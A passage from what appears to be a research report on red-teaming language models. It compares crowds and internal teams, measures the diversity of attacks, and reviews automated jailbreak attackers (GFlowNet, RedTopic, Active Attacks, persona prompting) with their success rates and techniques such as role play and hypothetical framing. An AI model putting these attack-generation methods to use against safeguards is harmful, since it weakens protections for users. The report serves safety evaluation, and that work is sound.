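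One practitioner combined three automatic judges in the hope that each would catch the others' mistakes. Wan's results suggest that a team could also have people read only the answers the judges disagree on and still review most of the real successes. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and the other 112, about a ninth of the total, contained 39 of the 48 real successes.

Raters also disagree, as Anthropic's reviewers did in 2022. Weidinger and colleagues had two people rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. For attacks on a particular group, the raters normally belonged to that group. The researchers kept all the ratings, so a training team could treat a disputed example differently from a clear one.

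### What comparable reports must disclose

Drawing on recommendations in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and by Wan and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues, a report on a red team should include at least the following:

- the instructions, including any examples and definitions of harm
- who the testers were, how long they had and what earned them money
- which version of the model they attacked, and which safeguards were on
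- what counted as one attempt, and how many attempts each goal allowed
- what counted as harm, and whether an answer had to be usable or only had to show willingness to help
- the judge's version, prompt and pass mark
- how often the judge disagreed with people on a labelled sample, separately for each model and each method of attack

Success rates also don't show differences in severity, but a scale such as Anthropic's could. If publishing the exact instructions would help attackers, a company can describe them along the 13 dimensions instead.

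Disclosure lets readers see that two teams worked under different rules, but it can't correct for the difference. A developer with both a crowd and an internal team can make their findings easier to compare by giving both teams the same instructions, mixing their conversations together with names removed, and having the same people judge every conversation.

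## Measuring the diversity of attacks

The main argument for crowdsourced red-teaming is that many people will find more kinds of failure than a few employees. Success rates don't measure this, though they allow a fair comparison between a crowd and an internal team if both work under the same rules and judges. Researchers measure variety in several ways, and two of these measures can rank the same teams in opposite orders.

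### Counting harm categories

The simplest measure is the number of harm categories in which at least one attack succeeded. In an invented example, a crowd has 1,000 successful attacks on a chatbot, spread over ten categories: 600, 200, 100, 50, 20, 10, 10, 5, 3 and 2. An internal team has 100 successes, 20 in each of five categories. By this measure, the crowd's attacks are more diverse, because they cover ten categories and the team's cover five.

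But the crowd also has ten times as many successes, and a larger collection will usually contain more rare items. One correction, which ecologists call rarefaction, is to draw 100 of the crowd's successes at random and see how many categories remain. Each success has a 90% chance of being left out, so a category with n successes disappears with a probability of about 0.9^n. Adding up the chances that each category survives gives the expected number:

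expected categories = sum of (1 − 0.9^n) over all categories

For the crowd, this comes to about seven.

Neither count reflects the fact that 60% of the crowd's successes fall into one category. The effective number of categories does. If p is a category's share of the successes, then:

H = −(sum of p × ln p over all categories)

effective number = e^H

H is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when all categories are equally common. The effective number is how many equally common categories would produce that entropy. The internal team's five equal categories give an effective number of 5. For the crowd, H is about 1.235 and the effective number is 3.4.

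| Measure | Crowd | Internal team |
|---|---|---|
| Categories found | 10 | 5 |
| Categories expected among 100 successes | about 7 | 5 |
| Effective number of categories | 3.4 | 5 |

The plain count suits a search for blind spots, where one success proves that a weakness exists. The count at equal size is better for judging how varied each group's successes are, but it ignores cost. If the crowd's 1,000 successes cost no more than the team's 100, the developer has no reason to discard 900 of them.

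The effective number suits a collection that will be used for training unchanged, because the model would train on 300 times as many examples from the crowd's largest category as from its smallest. But a developer can easily raise a low effective number by discarding examples from the largest categories. Keeping at most 20 of the crowd's successful attacks per category leaves 130 attacks, still covering all ten categories, and raises the effective number to about 8.3. The internal team's data covers only five categories, and discarding examples can't add more.

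All three figures depend on the list of categories. Splitting "hate speech" into five groups would raise them without adding any attacks, and a harm missing from the list, as caste was from the American test used in Singapore, does not count toward them. The figures also don't distinguish between attacks within a category. Four of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* warned that a dataset with good coverage may still be redundant, because many prompts may differ by only a few words. Sorting attacks into categories also takes work, and Ganguli and colleagues had harm labels for only about 3% of their crowd's attacks.

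### Distances between texts

A program can measure variety without a list of categories by using embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine distance between vectors u and v is:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine distance between the embedding vectors of two attacks is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Researchers usually report the average over pairs of attacks.

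This measure can count new wording as a new subject. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a topic distance based on embeddings from Llama Guard, a safety classifier trained to recognize kinds of harm. The paper scored sets of prompts that varied in topic, in template (the wording around the request) or in both. The scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Set of prompts | Sentence distance | Topic distance |
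|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 21 to 27 | 11 to 15 |
| Many templates, all about malware | 49 | 3 |
| Many templates, all about economic harm | 50 | 5 |
| Many templates, many topics | 56 | 16 |

By sentence distance, the malware prompts were about twice as varied as prompts that covered many topics with one template. Topic distance reversed the order, but it depends on the classifier. With a different classifier, DuoGuard, the economic-harm prompts again scored higher than the sets that covered many topics with one template.

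Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *Active Attacks*. One automated attacker scored well on cosine distance even though it repeatedly generated rewordings of a question about how to find somebody's home address. They proposed a categorical distance, which amounts to the chance that two randomly chosen attacks belong to different harm categories. In the invented example, that chance is 59% for the crowd and 81% for the internal team.

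The length of attacks also affects embedding distances. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured attacks from a single untrained attacker and found average distances of about 0.25 between short attacks and 0.20 between long ones. A crowd that writes brief messages could therefore look more varied than employees who write long ones.

Distance also doesn't measure success, so random text would score very well. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program to group similar successful attacks and count the groups. One attacker succeeded in 92% of 1,024 attempts, but its successes formed only three groups. This count favours attackers with more successes. Kwon and colleagues' method had about 950 successes in 134 groups. Jailbreak-R1, another automated attacker, had only about 75 successes, but nearly every one was in a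 group of its own, so they were more varied for their number.

### Counting techniques

A red team can cover every harm category with a single technique, so a developer who wants to defend against jailbreaks also needs to know how many techniques the attacks use. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 covered many kinds of harm but missed a successful type of role-play attack that the company's staff found, and counting harm categories would not have revealed the gap.

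Techniques are harder to count than harms because one message can combine several. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 list every tactic in users' jailbreaks. Tava used a simpler method and had a program match each successful attack to the closest of seven descriptions, such as role play or hypothetical framing. An attack that combined two techniques received only one label, and nobody checked the labels by hand. Counting techniques also doesn't reveal gaps in subject matter, since a team could use all seven to ask about the same crime.

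### Comparisons between crowds and internal teams

A literature search found no study that gave a crowd and an internal team the same model, budget and judge, and none that trained one copy of a model on a crowd's attacks and another on an internal team's. The search therefore produced no real figures to replace the invented ones above. The closest studies compare human attackers with automated ones.

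*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) compared several sets of model-written attacks with the crowdworkers' attacks in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. No source was best overall, because the sets that drew more offensive replies tended to be less varied. The paper concluded that people and models find different failures and complement each other. Its main measure of variety was word overlap, which has the same weakness as sentence distance.

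*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared people and automated attackers on the same challenges. The automated attackers had a higher success rate on most of them, especially those that rewarded systematic search, while people sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. These success rates don't measure how varied the attacks were. Comparing people with automated attackers is also difficult because, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out, human competitors differ greatly in skill and an automated attempt costs far less than a human one.

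### How trained attackers lose variety

Automated attackers, like small teams, can lack the variety of a crowd, so they may not be able to replace one. They are usually trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each successful attack, so once an attacker finds a method that works, it gets no extra reward for finding another. In the 2022 paper, 78% of the attacks from one such model contained the word "invisible". *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) added a reward for variety, and when the researchers removed it, the attacker used a very narrow set of prompts.

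Tava followed this process step by step and reproduced a loss of variety that Microsoft researchers had reported earlier in 2026. A 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender trained against each other for 12 rounds, in three runs. Tava repeatedly had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, then measured the average distance between attacks on the same request.

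By the end of training, the spread of the attacker's attacks had fallen by 37% to 39%. Its first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. In two runs the attacks at first became more varied, so a short test could have missed the decline. Hypothetical framing grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% late in training.

Some of the measured loss came from the attacks getting longer. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%, though with wider margins of error. Tava also used interim results to decide when to stop, which can make the margins look smaller than they are.

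The defender was trained on successful attacks in every round, so updating the defender was not enough to keep this attacker's output diverse. Yun and colleagues also retrain the target on the attacks found so far, but they then reset the attacker to its original state. The earlier attacks no longer earn a reward, and the reset attacker has no learned tendency to repeat them. Diversity increased over about five rounds and then levelled off. The reset may explain why the two results differ, but the studies also used different training methods and measures.

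### The price of covering more topics

Ding and colleagues built RedTopic to reward topic variety directly. The attacker receives an everyday text, such as a snippet from Reddit, and writes an attack that fits the situation. Its main reward uses harmonic means to combine harmfulness, topic distance and fit, so even very harmful attacks earn a low reward if their topics are repetitive. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5.

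The results below are for attacks on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The last column is roughly the success rate multiplied by the topic distance, so attackers score higher when their attacks are both successful and varied.

| Attacker | Success rate | Topic distance (× 100) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, an earlier trained attacker | 82.7% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| CALM with an added reward for topic variety | 51.8% | 3.6 | 1.9 |
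| ASTRAL, which works from a list of harmful topics | 6.6% | 13.7 | 0.9 |
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| RedTopic without the reward for fit | 61.8% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| RedTopic with broad harm topics instead of everyday texts | 6.7% | 28.3 | 1.9 |

CALM's attacks often succeeded, but they kept returning to the topic of assassins. Rewarding it for new topics more than tripled its topic distance but reduced its successes by over a third. RedTopic has the best combined score, but its training rewarded the same topic distance that the score uses, which gave it an advantage over most of the other methods.

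A low success rate may be acceptable in exchange for more varied attacks when each attempt costs almost nothing. Three quarters of RedTopic's attacks on GPT-4o failed, but a developer can run the program for longer to find more that succeed. Accepting the same failure rate from a crowd paid by the hour would be much more expensive.

### Simulated people

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had a model imitate people with different backgrounds. It added personas to RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests in various styles. Some personas were "red-teaming experts", such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers wrote four by hand and had a model invent others to suit each request. Each version of the program produced 2,000 prompts. In the table, word variety is 1 minus the average word overlap between prompts.

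| Persona | Success rate | Word variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 28% | 0.51 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 18% | 0.49 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13% | 0.54 |
| Experts invented for each request | 23% | 0.62 |
| Users invented for each request | 15% | 0.67 |

A single expert persona raised the success rate but made the prompts more alike. Inventing a new expert each time doubled the baseline success rate without reducing variety. Invented users gave the most variety but raised the success rate less. The gains in variety are modest, and word overlap cannot show whether a prompt raises a new subject or just mentions a different job. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers, so its blind spots could affect every stage.

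Deng and colleagues warn that personas can be stereotypical and are "far from capturing actual, diverse human expertise and lived experience". One of the most distinctive phrases in the successful prompts from the stay-at-home mother persona was "mom discreetly". The Korean graduates who attacked a stereotype about themselves drew on events in their own lives, and a model would have to know about those events to imitate their attacks. Personas are an easy way to vary the wording and setting of attacks, but there is no evidence yet that they find the culturally specific harms that native speakers found.

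### Training on varied attacks

Several studies have tested whether varied attacks also make better training data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Where ordinary reinforcement learning favours the single best-scoring prompt, a GFlowNet learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If only three attacks worked, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write them 36%, 32% and 32% of the time. Training reduces this penalty:

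(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

Here p(x) is the probability of writing prompt x, R(x) is its reward, and Z is an estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. The penalty is zero when p(x) equals R(x)/Z. Lee and colleagues then collected the best prompts and trained a new attacker to imitate them, which made the results less sensitive to the settings of the first stage.

Researchers generated 1,024 prompts with each of six methods, paired the prompts with refusals, and trained a separate copy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on each set. The copy trained on the GFlowNet method's prompts was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods. None of the other five copies could reliably withstand the GFlowNet attacks.

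However, the sets differed in more than variety. One method's prompts had a 0% success rate against Gemma, so the copy trained on them saw only attacks that did not work. Another method succeeded 98% of the time by repeating almost the same prompt, but its prompts failed completely against nine of ten other models. Unsurprisingly, a model learns more from 1,024 varied attacks than from 1,024 near-copies. It is less clear whether a moderate difference in variety, such as one might find between a crowd and an internal team, also matters.

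Yun and colleagues provide a closer comparison because their attacker used the same GFlowNet method with a retrained target and regular restarts. They trained four small models on each method's prompts and measured what share of the attacks from all the methods each model withstood. They also tested whether prompts found by attacking one 1.5-billion-parameter model could protect nine other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The last column averages their results for those nine models.

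| Source of training prompts | Attacks withstood, four original models | Attacks withstood, nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 39.6% | not reported |
| Model shown five example attacks | 52.3% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 72.7% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% | 98.6% |

On the nine other models, GFlowNet prompts did only slightly better than prompts from a model that had seen just a few examples. This weakens the case for Lee's method but strengthens the case for variety, since Yun and colleagues had found that GFlowNet attacks concentrate in a few categories. The test included attacks from Active Attacks, which favoured the models trained on them. A fairer comparison tests each method's attacks against models trained on the other's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31% of the time against models trained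 on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against models trained on Active Attacks prompts.

Kwon and colleagues changed the GFlowNet training to compare pairs of prompts, so it no longer needs the estimate Z, which had made training unstable. They then trained copies of a small Qwen model on four attackers' prompts and attacked each copy with their own method.

| Source of training prompts | Groups of successful attacks | Success rate of Kwon's method after training |
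|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 83.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 56.3% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 22.5% |
| Kwon's method | 134 | 0.8% |

Without this training, Kwon's method succeeded 92.6% of the time. The most varied set gave by far the best protection, and no attacker in the study succeeded against the copy trained on it more than 0.8% of the time. Among the other sets, however, having more groups did not consistently mean better protection. GFlowNet's 18 groups protected the model better than Jailbreak-R1's 75, perhaps because Kwon's method is closely related to GFlowNet and writes similar attacks. How closely the training attacks resemble the test attacks may matter as much as how varied they are.

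Ding and colleagues ran a smaller test on a model derived from GPT-2. Training it on RedTopic's prompts raised its refusal rate on two sets of harmful prompts by an average of 25% compared with training it on prompts from DiveR-CT, an earlier attacker whose attacks succeeded more often but varied less. The two sets came from other researchers, so the test is better evidence about new attacks, though GPT-2 dates from 2019.

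These experiments used model-written attacks and automated judges, mostly on small models. Lee's and Yun's teams found little change in general ability after training, but their tests do not measure over-refusal. Over-refusal was a risk because the safety examples were attacks paired with refusals, and Jiang and colleagues had found that safety data without harmless prompts causes severe over-refusal.

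The methods also differed in how often their attacks succeeded, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of variety. A developer with a large collection of human-written attacks could isolate it by drawing two equal-sized sets from the successful ones, one at random and one spread evenly over harms and techniques, and training a copy of the model on each. A random set of 100 attacks from the hypothetical crowd's data would contain about 60 from a single category.
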